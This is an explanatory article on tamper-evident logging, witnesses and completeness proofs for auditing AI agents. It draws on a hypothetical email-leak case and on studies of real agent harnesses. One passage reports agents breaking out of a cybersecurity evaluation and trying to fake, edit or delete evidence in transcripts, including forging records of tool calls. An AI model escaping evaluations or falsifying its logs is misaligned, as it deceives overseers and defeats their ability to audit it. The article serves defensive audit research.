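# Secure Auditing and Authentication for AI Systems: Requirements and Open Research Problems

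## What do secure auditing and authentication mean for an AI system?

Secure auditing of an AI system means keeping records of what the system did so that an outsider can check them later, even if someone with a reason to deceive has had the chance to tamper with them. Authentication means establishing where something came from, such as which person approved an action, which model wrote a text, or which company trained the model. Both ideas are older than AI. Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* calls authentication, authorization and auditing the "gold standard" of computer security. Authentication answers who said something, authorization answers who may do what, and auditing answers what happened and why. These questions are harder to answer for AI agents (programs that use a model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out), mainly because the program being audited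 often writes the record.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented case. A firm runs a document agent that may read one folder of files, summarize it and send documents by email. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026, the agent emails an attachment to a press address outside the firm. The agent's log contains a confirmation, clicked in its chat window under the account of a user called Alvarez. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, has logged the delivery. But the authorization server, which issues formal permissions, holds no permission that covers this email.

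Suppose the client whose papers these were finds out and complains. The client's lawyer will first want to know whether anyone has edited the agent's log since 6 March, which is a question of integrity. The lawyer also has to ask whether the log is complete. At another point in Zhao's case, the agent's log passes every integrity check but lists only three external emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the same account. Finally, the lawyer has to ask who authorised the email. A click in a chat window does not meet the firm's policy, which requires a permission that names the recipient and the exact attachment and that a signed-in person approves before the email is sent.

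Two further questions are not part of Zhao's case but follow from it. The first is which model wrote the summary. The firm may say that it used the version its auditor had tested, but Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that customers who reach a model over the internet cannot verify which model they are using, and the provider may be running a cheaper one. The second is where the model came from, including who trained it, on what data, and whether anyone has altered it since. People will have the same doubt about the origin of the leaked document once copies circulate and nobody is sure whether the agent or a prankster wrote them.

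### Who checks whom, and against what adversary

The audited party is whoever's conduct is in question, which in Zhao's case is the agent together with the team that runs it. The verifier is whoever does the checking, such as the client, a regulator, or an expert for a court. A threat model is an explicit list of what the adversary can and cannot do. Without one, nobody can test a claim that a system is secure.

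Zhao assumes that the audited party writes its own records and may sign them, and that it may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. Zhao also assumes that the gateway and the authorization server, which other teams run, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter those records. Any of these assumptions may be false in a real firm. The assumption that the audited party never invents an action seems the most generous, since an agent that reports work it has not done would violate it.

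The verifier also needs a specific claim to check. "A person approves every external email" is too vague because it doesn't specify a policy, a period or any records. Zhao rewrites it to cover every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. The verifier checks those emails against one version of one written policy, using three named logs as evidence and a decision rule fixed beforehand. The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The 6 March email alone contradicts the claim, provided the authorization server's log is complete for the time in which someone could have issued the permission. If the server had lost that log, the verdict on the email would be "undecidable", because a permission could have existed without appearing in the remaining records.

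How useful each record is as evidence depends on who the adversary is. If an outside intruder got into the agent through a malicious plug-in and sent the email, the firm is a victim and wants the truth as much as the verifier does. However, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious skills or tools can overwrite. The firm can prevent this with ordinary system administration, by allowing only the agent's runtime software to write to the log and keeping the log in storage that accepts new entries but no changes. Entries from before the break-in then survive, but anything the agent writes afterwards may be the intruder's work.

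If the firm itself wants the email to disappear, that storage offers little protection, because the firm owns the disks and holds the signing keys, so it can write and sign a new log without the email. The other two logs also help less than they seemed to. In Zhao's case, the firm's IT department exports the gateway log and its identity team exports the permission log, so both are independent of the agent's team but not of management. The verifier needs something from outside the firm, such as the recipient's copy of the email, or a checkpoint of the log that another party has held since before the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder built for this situation, which anchors its records on a blockchain (a public ledger that many parties maintain jointly) so that third parties can check them without trusting the operator. Completeness is not one of the recorder's stated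 goals, so a firm that never gave it the email would still pass the check.

The third possible adversary is the agent itself, which may have been redirected by a hostile document or trained badly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), through its cybersecurity centre, has called for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems themselves. An agent can mislead without forging anything, either by acting through a route that the logging software does not monitor or by recording its own approval. The firm's gateway is again good evidence here, because the agent does not control it.

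### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Nearly every method in this field relies on three cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, the function used in Zhao's case, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of the 6 March attachment begins with 41ab and ends with 07. If the firm later gives the lawyer a milder document and swears that it was the attachment, the lawyer can compute its hash and see that it differs from the one in the gateway's log, even if the gateway did not keep the document. But anyone can compute a hash, so a person who can replace both the document and the recorded hash can do so without being detected.

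A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. The signer computes the signature with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Balan and colleagues give the usual security goal, which is that an adversary who has collected many signed messages should still find it infeasible to produce a valid signature on a new message. In Zhao's case, the process worked as intended for an email of 4 March. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that Alvarez had approved a permission for its recipient and attachment hash, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. The server had signed the permission, so changing one letter of the recipient's address in it would make the signature check fail.

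A commitment lets someone fix a piece of information now and reveal it later, or never. It has to be hiding (the published value reveals nothing about the contents) and binding (nobody can open it to different contents). As a simple example, someone can commit to the answer "yes" by picking a long random number, hashing "yes" together with that number, and publishing the result. Without the random number, a reader could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Later the committer reveals the answer and the number, and everyone can recompute the hash to check it. In the email dispute, it would be useful to have a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the provider had published one on 1 March, an auditor could later check whether the model being audited is the one the provider committed to, and competitors would have learned nothing about the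 model from the commitment.

None of this proves that a statement is true. If the agent signs the entry "Alvarez approved this email", the signature establishes that someone with the agent's key wrote those words, and it would verify even if Alvarez had never approved the email. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a weather report. A program can prove that it fetched the report from a given website, but this does not prove that it is raining in New York. The paper adds that a source's reputation is often a decent proxy for the quality of its data, which is reasonable but helps little in a dispute where the source is the accused. A signature also identifies a key rather than a person. Somebody may have stolen the key, or several people may share the account, which is why Zhao leaves the sender of the fourth email unresolved. Finally, a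 valid permission does not show what the person who approved it understood.

### How these became named research problems

Much of the agenda for AI goes back to an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco and the resulting report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). In it, Brundage, Avin and colleagues observed that AI companies had adopted ethics principles that outsiders could not hold them to. They called instead for verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. One of their reasons was that competing developers who cannot check each other's promises have a motive to cut corners before others do.

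Two of their ten recommendations on institutions, software and hardware are most relevant here. They found that AI systems "lack traceable logs" of how people designed, built and operated them, and they wanted standards bodies to work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses. They modelled this proposal on flight recorders and the documentation that safety standards already require in industries such as nuclear power. They also wanted security features in AI chips, or at least agreed practice for using secure hardware. They discussed tamperproofing as one of several design considerations for audit trails, which suggests that they were more concerned about missing records than forged ones.

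*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024, revised 2025) lists specific research questions on the subject. It distinguishes assessment, such as finding out what data a model was trained on, from verification, such as confirming or refuting a developer's claim that the model was trained on a particular dataset. Twenty-four of its example questions concern verification, including how to confirm that the model an auditor examined is the model in use, and how to make watermarks (hidden signals in generated content) withstand deliberate removal. The paper does not promise that solutions exist, and it calls many of the tools it discusses hypothetical.

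Reuel and colleagues list eight problem areas under verification, but agent activity logs are not among them. These logs became a prominent concern as agents began to send emails and make payments. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) begin with an email much like the one above and argue that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless it produces and preserves trustworthy evidence. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in certain products. Zhao objects that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

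### Four grades of difficulty

"Unsolved" can mean several different things, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

Something is impossible under stated assumptions if there is a proof that no method can achieve it while those assumptions hold. For example, a hash function with 256-bit fingerprints, such as SHA-256, must have collisions (different inputs with the same fingerprint) however it is designed, because there are twice as many 257-bit inputs as possible fingerprints.

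For other things, no method is known, but nobody has proved that none exists. Balan and colleagues note that anyone can prove SHA-256 collisions exist without knowing one, and nobody has found any. The hash's usefulness depends on nobody being able to find them. This is weaker assurance than a proof, since future research may show how to do it. MD5, an older hash function, was no longer considered collision-resistant after cryptographers produced collisions for it in 2004.

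Other methods work but need too much computation or cover too few cases. For example, AI models can run on data that stays encrypted, but Reuel and colleagues estimate that even the best techniques slow them down about a hundredfold. A two-second answer would take more than three minutes. That estimate is based on work from 2019 to 2023, so the slowdown may be smaller now, and engineering can usually reduce this kind of problem.

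The last group consists of methods that are ready but little used. Lampson mentions a large company in which more than half of the installed database servers had a blank administrator password. His explanation is that people use as little security as they can because it is a nuisance and the danger usually looks small. More research does not help much with this kind of problem, but simpler setup, a legal duty or a bad scare might.

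A problem's grade depends on its threat model, as the email case shows. Protecting the agent's log against an outside intruder is mostly a matter of adopting existing methods. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it runs and keeps tamper-evident records, but only two of the existing approaches they surveyed protected their records in any such way. Under Zhao's model, it is impossible to show that the log omits no unapproved email using only records that the audited party wrote, because a history with a hidden email and a history without one can leave identical logs. That proof no longer applies if someone outside the audited party runs the mail gateway, but the verifier must still be satisfied that no email can leave by another route.

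## How can a log be kept so that later changes to it are detected?

Suppose that in April the firm from the email case deletes its agent's entry for 6 March. If the log is an ordinary text file, the client's lawyer can't detect the deletion. Signing each line separately wouldn't help much, because the signatures on the remaining lines would still be valid. The usual solution is to make every entry depend on the entries before it, so that deleting one causes a mismatch elsewhere. This doesn't prevent deletion. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach judged prevention impractical when a dishonest party holds the records, and aimed for detection instead.

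### Chaining entries together

Scientists have long used laboratory notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages, filled in order with no blanks, which make it hard to add an idea later. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, start from this example and seek the same protection for digital documents, even if the company issuing the timestamps is dishonest.

In their scheme, a client sends the timestamping service the hash of a document. The service replies with a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the client's number, the document's hash and some data that link it to the previous certificate. For request number n, the linking data are

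*L*ₙ = (*t*ₙ₋₁, *id*ₙ₋₁, *y*ₙ₋₁, H(*L*ₙ₋₁))

where *t*, *id* and *y* are the time, client number and document hash of the previous request, and H is a hash function. Since *L*ₙ contains a hash of *L*ₙ₋₁, which contains a hash of *L*ₙ₋₂, each certificate depends on all the earlier ones. This is a hash chain. The service also tells each client who made the next request, so a sceptic can call that person and check that the two certificates fit together.

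A service can't backdate a document to last Tuesday because it would have to insert the document's hash into the certificates it issued just after that time, which other people already hold. It can't postdate a document either, because the certificate must contain data from requests that haven't arrived yet. According to Haber and Stornetta, the only remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of fake certificates longer than any challenger will bother to follow.

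An agent's log usually has a simpler chain, in which each entry stores the hash of the one before. If the firm deletes the entry for 6 March, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. But there are no other clients to check with, so the firm can hide the deletion by recomputing every later hash. At the speed measured for *Agent Flight Recorder*, about 48 microseconds per entry, recomputing 100,000 entries would take roughly five seconds.

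### Keys that change and disappear

In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a design for a log on a machine that an intruder may later take over. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses this key to compute a tag for the first entry, and nobody without the key can produce that tag. It then hashes the key to get a new key for the second entry, erases the old key, and repeats these steps for every entry.

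An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only key 1,001. Nobody knows how to run a good hash function backwards, so the intruder can't work out key 1,000 or forge the tag on any earlier entry. Cryptographers call this forward security. The trusted computer kept the first key, so it can recompute all the others and check every tag.

The scheme protects only entries written before the break-in. The intruder can write anything from entry 1,001 onwards. They can also delete the last hundred entries and pretend that the machine crashed there, unless the trusted computer knows how many entries to expect. In the email case, the scheme would protect earlier entries from a malicious plug-in that arrived on 6 March. It would do little against the firm, which could keep a copy of the first key instead of erasing it. Crosby and Wallach therefore drop the assumption that the log's operator starts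 out honest, and have outside auditors repeatedly ask the operator for proofs.

### A Merkle tree of eight entries

Hash chains are slow to check, because a lawyer who holds only the latest hash has to work through everything that came after an old entry to find out whether it belongs to the chain. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, solved this with a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had invented for directories of public keys. Like a knockout tournament, to which they compare it, the structure combines hashes in pairs, with each pair producing one new hash, until only one hash remains.

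Take a log with eight entries, e1 to e8:

```
h1 = H(e1)   h2 = H(e2)   ...   h8 = H(e8)

h12 = H(h1, h2)    h34 = H(h3, h4)
h56 = H(h5, h6)    h78 = H(h7, h8)

h1234 = H(h12, h34)    h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)
```

The root depends on every character of all eight entries. A checkpoint consists of this root and the number of entries, usually with the operator's signature. (Real systems also put a 0 byte in front of an entry and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

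Suppose the lawyer holds the root, and the firm hands over entry 3, claiming it was in the log. The firm must also supply the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The lawyer hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with that to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get a root. If this root matches the checkpoint, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form. The lawyer can check this without seeing the other seven entries.

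Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured proof sizes in PunkGo, a program that records AI agents' actions on a personal computer. A proof needed 4 hashes for a log of 10 entries and 14 for a log of 10,000. At 32 bytes per hash, the larger proof is 448 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach report a proof of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain. Both figures are plausible. Since 80 million is between 2²⁶ and 2²⁷, the proof needs 27 hashes, which take up 540 bytes at 20 bytes per hash or 864 bytes at 32. The rest of the 3 KB is presumably the event itself, a signature and other data that the prototype sends. In the hash chain, a randomly chosen event is on average 40 million entries from the end, and 40 million hashes of 20 bytes take up 800 MB.

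Their main contribution was a version of the tree that also links old checkpoints to new ones. Say the lawyer obtained a checkpoint when the log had six entries and the root was H(h1234, h56). The log now has eight, and the lawyer wants to know whether the first six are still the same. The firm sends h1234, h56 and h78. The lawyer hashes h1234 with h56 and compares the result with the old root. Then they hash h56 with h78 to get h5678, hash h1234 with that, and compare the result with the new root. If the firm had changed entry 3 since the old checkpoint, it would need one value of h1234 to match the old root and a different one to match the new root, but it can send only one. This is called a consistency proof, and its size also grows with the logarithm of the log's length.

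Keeping such a log took little computing power even in 2009, when a prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing.

A log may also have to remain verifiable after its hash function is broken, as MD5 was. Bayer and colleagues showed that a timestamp stays valid if someone uses a newer method to timestamp the document and its old certificate together before the old method is broken. The 1991 paper had suggested renewing only the certificate, which doesn't work once people can find collisions for the hash function used on the documents.

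Certificate Transparency brought Merkle-tree logs into everyday use. Browsers use certificates to help decide whether a website is genuine. A certificate is a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a site. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a site's certificate to the wrong person. Under the standard that Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper wrote in 2013, certificates go into public logs, where site owners can look for ones they never requested. According to Zhang, the system protects billions of certificates.

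Agent logs can use the same data structure, but it reveals tampering only if someone examines the log, as Crosby and Wallach point out. Website owners have a reason to read the certificate logs, whereas a firm's agent log is usually private and may go unread until something goes wrong.

### What an insider can still do, and how witnesses help

A Merkle tree alone doesn't stop the firm from rebuilding the whole log. Halo-record, a small open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, keeps a hash chain of an agent's actions that anyone can check without a key or an account. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes how to defeat such a chain by deleting a day's embarrassing records and recomputing the hashes. The new file is perfectly consistent, so it passes the same check.

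The remedy is a witness, a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores a checkpoint (the number of entries and the latest hash). If the client's lawyer, or anyone the lawyer trusts, holds a checkpoint from 7 March, the firm can't produce a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the rewritten log. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing the root in a daily newspaper advertisement, because libraries in many places would keep copies on microfilm.

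The witness protects only the entries covered by its latest checkpoint. If checkpoints go out at midnight and the agent sends the email at ten in the morning, the firm has fourteen hours to remove the entry without detection.

Cutting off the end of a log is harder to detect than changing the middle, because there are no later entries to check against. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a test of edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected changes at nine of the positions but missed those at the final event. Adding a Merkle tree over each batch of 100 events allowed detection at all ten, because the recorder had stored the hashes of each batch's events when it closed the batch. But a firm that owns the disk can replace those hashes as well, and the paper acknowledges that detecting a cut-off end after a takeover requires copies kept elsewhere.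 A witness can detect the missing entries from the entry count, since a checkpoint for 10,000 entries shows that a log with only 9,990 has been cut. A dishonest operator may then send checkpoints late, so someone also has to watch for delays.

The firm could also keep two logs, showing the client one that contains the 6 March email and its insurer one that doesn't. If the firm only appends to each log from then on, the client and insurer can check consistency proofs for years without finding anything wrong. Security researchers call this a split view. In the tests in *Agent Flight Recorder*, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any of the ten forked logs, but comparison with a root stored externally exposed all of them.

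Readers can catch a split view by comparing checkpoints. If the client and the insurer hold signed checkpoints for the same number of entries but with different roots, they have proof that the operator cheated. But the two may never be in contact. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) recounts in *NovaFabric* that the standard for Certificate Transparency identified this risk and called for clients to share checkpoints, but left the details for later. NovaFabric, which records and seals runs of AI agents, instead uses a method devised by Ewa Syta and colleagues, in which several witnesses sign every checkpoint. Each witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers reject any checkpoint without enough signatures.

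The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might collude with the operator. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, *c* of them corrupt, and readers accept a history only if it has *k* signatures. To get two conflicting histories accepted, the operator needs 2*k* signatures in total. Honest witnesses sign at most one of the two histories and corrupt witnesses sign both, so the operator can collect at most *n* + *c* signatures. The fraud is therefore possible only if *c* is at least 2*k* − *n*.

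With five witnesses and a threshold of three, the operator needs to corrupt only one witness to get two conflicting checkpoints signed. Two honest witnesses sign one checkpoint, the other two sign the other, and the corrupt witness signs both. A threshold of four forces the operator to corrupt three witnesses, but then the log can't issue valid checkpoints when two witnesses are offline. If enough witnesses collude, their signatures offer no protection, and the fraud is detected only if somebody else kept an old checkpoint and compares it with the log. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

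Haber and Stornetta had another way of making collusion hard, which was to select witnesses using the document's hash. The hash seeds a random-number generator that selects *k* people from a public directory, and all of them have to sign. If half the people in the directory are corrupt and the scheme requires forty signatures, a forger needs to try about a trillion variants of the document to get a set of witnesses who are all accomplices. Even if 90% are corrupt, about 260 witnesses give the same protection. However, all the witnesses have to be reachable and willing to sign at once.

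### What agent loggers cost in 2026

The July 2026 attack on the AI model host Hugging Face showed that agents may themselves try to tamper with records. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. In a few demonstrations, the agents managed to fake records of tool calls. Checkpoints held elsewhere would have exposed edits to entries they already covered, but not records that were fake from the start.

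*Agent Flight Recorder* chains every event, builds a Merkle tree over each batch, and places a 32-byte hash for the batch on a blockchain. The event contents stay in separate encrypted storage, which makes personal data easier to erase later. In runs of 10,000 synthetic events on one Apple computer, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. A real system could prepare the transaction in the background. The test on real agent traces covered only 38 events from five coding tasks.

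The system misses events that never reach the recorder, and it doesn't guarantee that entries written after an intruder takes over the machine are true. It also can't recover lost records. If the firm loses the encrypted storage and has no copy, the hash on the blockchain shows that a log existed but not what was in it.

NovaFabric packs each agent run into a signed file of 76 KB on average, with a timestamp from an outside authority and an entry in a Merkle-tree log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili compared 100 recorded runs with 100 unrecorded ones. The recorded runs were 1.8% faster at the median and 3.2% slower on average, with a confidence interval from 10.5% faster to 16.9% slower. Recording can't speed an agent up, so the test shows only that any slowdown was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs on a machine without a graphics processor.

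Verification rejected files with a changed field, a removed seal or an altered timestamp. The test did not include split views, so the witness signatures remain untested. The paper's design does not record the model's internal reasoning or guarantee legal compliance, and its checks cannot detect a false file signed by someone who holds the key.

PunkGo is slower, at 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, but this hardly matters for a personal agent that performs a few thousand actions a day. Zhang's threat model excludes anyone with full administrator rights, since they can stop the program and rebuild the tree. The owner of a personal computer normally has these rights, so PunkGo can show the owner what the agent did, but the owner can't use it to convince anyone else without outside checkpoints.

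### When a blockchain adds something

A blockchain is one kind of witness, but there are often simpler ones. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. Two companies that have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a cheap, simple option such as a shared transparency log (a public log like those used for certificates) or a timestamping authority. The case for a blockchain is strongest when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust, for instance because their agents dealt with each other only once.

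The cost depends mainly on which blockchain the firm uses. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the paper projects a cost of \$6,885 on Ethereum and \$2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Cutting the batches to 10 events raises the cost on the cheaper network to about \$23 but, at one event per second, shortens the unprotected period from 100 seconds to 10. These costs are based on assumed fees and an assumed price for Ethereum's currency.

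The parties do need a small prior agreement, despite the claim that they need none, because the client must know beforehand which blockchain account belongs to the firm. In this design, a verifier learns which account is the firm's from a signed statement that the firm itself publishes. If the firm can wait until a dispute to publish it, the firm can record two histories under two accounts and then name the one it prefers.

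The paper also didn't test any witnesses, so it has no measured evidence that a blockchain detects more than others do. Brömme, who also favours blockchains, accepts that timestamping services and transparency logs may do the same job under different trust assumptions. He adds that the order in which hashes reach a blockchain may reflect fees and network delays, so the logger still has to number the events itself.

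### Why so few agent logs have a witness

Protecting log entries after they are written is largely a solved problem. The main constructions are between 13 and 35 years old, and they add microseconds to actions that often take seconds. An outside witness needs to receive only a few dozen bytes every minute or so. Yet few agent logs have this protection. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven popular tools for tracing agents in June 2026 and found none that made its stored traces tamper-evident.

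Cloud providers have made more progress with their own records. Amazon provides signed digests that customers can use to check the files from CloudTrail, its log of calls to its cloud services. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that this check relies on Amazon's honesty, which is mainly a problem when Amazon is a party to the dispute. The digests also don't cover what an agent's model read and wrote.

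This is probably partly because the firm pays for the witness while its customers get most of the benefit. Kuan told Help Net Security that vendors will volunteer anyway "because it closes deals", since a buyer has little reason to trust a seller's own logs. He has a financial interest in this claim because he plans to fund halo-record with a paid witness service. He admits that most of its users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

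He also says that insurers have begun to ask about such logs and that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging. This would help only if someone also asks who holds the checkpoints, because otherwise a firm may be able to meet the requirement with a hash chain that it can rebuild in five seconds.

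## How can anyone tell that a log leaves nothing out?

A log with outside checkpoints can still omit an important email. If the agent never writes an entry for that email, the hash chain has no gap, and the witness stores a checkpoint of an incomplete log. Accountants treat missing entries as a separate problem. Zhao borrows from an international auditing standard that distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the records include every event). Hash chains and checkpoints establish neither, only that the entries haven't changed since someone wrote them. Official guidance can easily cover only the protection of existing entries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, calls for whoever deploys an agent to set up tamper-evidence and log protection.

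Entries can also go missing without anyone hiding them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when two programs wrote to the same log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning, and with eight programs the loss reached 31.32%. Numbering each program's entries would help reveal such losses, because a reader who finds entries 41 and 43 knows that 42 is missing, but it can't reveal an action that never received a number.

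Nian and colleagues have a similar problem measuring how much of an agent's run a log covers. If the log shows no approval step, their measure can't distinguish an approval that never happened from one that the logger missed. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary, and they call this an open measurement problem. Markers would help if the logger is faulty, but a logger set up to hide events could omit the markers too.

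### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that no method of reading the agent's own log can settle whether the log is complete. The proof needs two definitions. A world is one possible history of the period, together with the records it left behind. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" in a world where the claim is false or "contradicted" in a world where it is true. A sound rule may return "undecidable" in any world.

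Suppose in one world the agent sent two emails in March, a and b, each with a valid permission. In another world, it also sent a third email, c, without a permission and left it out of its log.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Mail gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |
| "Every email had a valid permission" | true | false |

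The agent's log contains a and b in both worlds, so a rule that uses only that log has to return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, which leaves "undecidable". Zhao's lemma generalises this to any two worlds that have the same records but differ on whether the claim is true.

The result on coverage follows from the lemma. Suppose that, whatever happened in March, the agent could have sent one more unapproved email without changing any of the independent records that the rule uses. Then no sound rule can return "supported". If a rule returned it when the claim was true, the agent could instead have sent the extra email and left it out of its log. The records would be the same, so the rule would still return "supported", which would now be wrong.

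Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's entries can't reveal an unlogged email. Such an email changes no entry, so the signatures and hashes verify whether or not the agent sent it. A firm could follow all the advice in the previous section, and still no one could tell from its log whether an email was missing.

A claim is "undecidable" here if the records don't settle it, however likely it is. Financial auditors form opinions from incomplete evidence by sampling and by deciding how large an error would have to be to matter. Zhao doesn't address either method. A lawyer who knows that the agent runs on ordinary, unmodified software may reasonably believe its log. The lawyer would be relying on that knowledge of the software, because the log would look the same if the software had been modified.

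### Why one email can refute the claim

A claim about every email is false if even one email breaks the policy. Zhao shows that two pieces of evidence are enough to refute the March claim, no matter how many other records are missing: a record that an email covered by the claim was sent, and a permission log that is complete for the relevant period and contains no permission for that email.

In the example, the gateway's entry for c shows that the email was sent but not whether anyone approved it. If the permission log is complete and has nothing covering c, the two records together give the verdict "contradicted". To support the claim instead, the lawyer would have to match every March email in the gateway's log to a valid permission and have a reason to believe that no email could leave by another route.

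So refutation also requires a complete log, but only from the authorization server. That log is probably easier to keep complete than the agent's, since the server can issue a permission and record it in a single step.

Refutation can also depend on Zhao's assumption that the audited party never invents an action. The gateway shows that the 6 March email went out, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. Firms rarely forge evidence against themselves, but a confused or hijacked agent might log a person's email as its own.

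### What real agents leave out

Zhao's email case is hypothetical, but *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the records that real agents leave. The title refers to the courtroom rule that what a party says about its own conduct doesn't prove it. An agent's log usually has this weakness because only its harness, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls, writes to it.

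In one study, a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that only the framework itself writes. A model from another vendor also found no such record. Human annotators re-checked only the one framework on which the two models' verdicts differed, so the finding rests mainly on the models.

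To test whether a hash chain would help, they added one to aider, a coding agent, and made the harness falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and all had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records. Zhao's result predicts this for the omissions. Both kinds of falsified record passed because the chain covers whatever the harness writes.

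SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left gaps in its logs even though nobody interfered with them. It accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 came in a reply with other calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and Dai and colleagues couldn't explain the remaining two.

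Since SWE-agent rejected nearly all of these calls, most of the missing entries are for attempts rather than completed actions. The gap may not matter much for a claim about what the agent did, but it would matter a great deal to an investigator who wants to know what the agent tried to do. Across 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses, the researchers found 33 with omissions or mislabelled entries that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

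### Whether a careful reader can notice

An expert might be able to spot a missing entry because the remaining entries no longer make sense together. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreate failures from real production systems, and six come from a standard collection of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, for 140 runs per model. Three of the harnesses also ran the tasks with GPT-5.5, for another 84 runs.

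The researchers then copied 115 records from the Claude runs and removed, rewrote or added one item in each copy. They kept improving the script that made these changes until a Claude model, shown the original and the copy side by side, identified the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing. Readers in the main test saw one record at a time, without knowing whether it was an original.

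| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Claude did best overall, catching about half of the alterations with few false alarms. Gemini caught more, mainly because it tended to flag everything, altered or not. But Claude flagged only 39% of the copies with an omission, compared with 66% of those with a fabrication.

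Omissions were even harder to detect in the falsified aider records. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as doubtful, along with 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Neither model could detect the missing replies, although both usually detected the invented paragraph.

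The same models were good at what people normally use these logs for, correctly naming the fault the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs. Readers may therefore trust a log that is excellent for debugging too much when somebody has a reason to falsify it.

### Adding a second writer

Both papers recommend a second writer, a party outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. For the email agent, the mail gateway already does this. Zhao wants official guidance to recommend that the operators of each deployment name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records.

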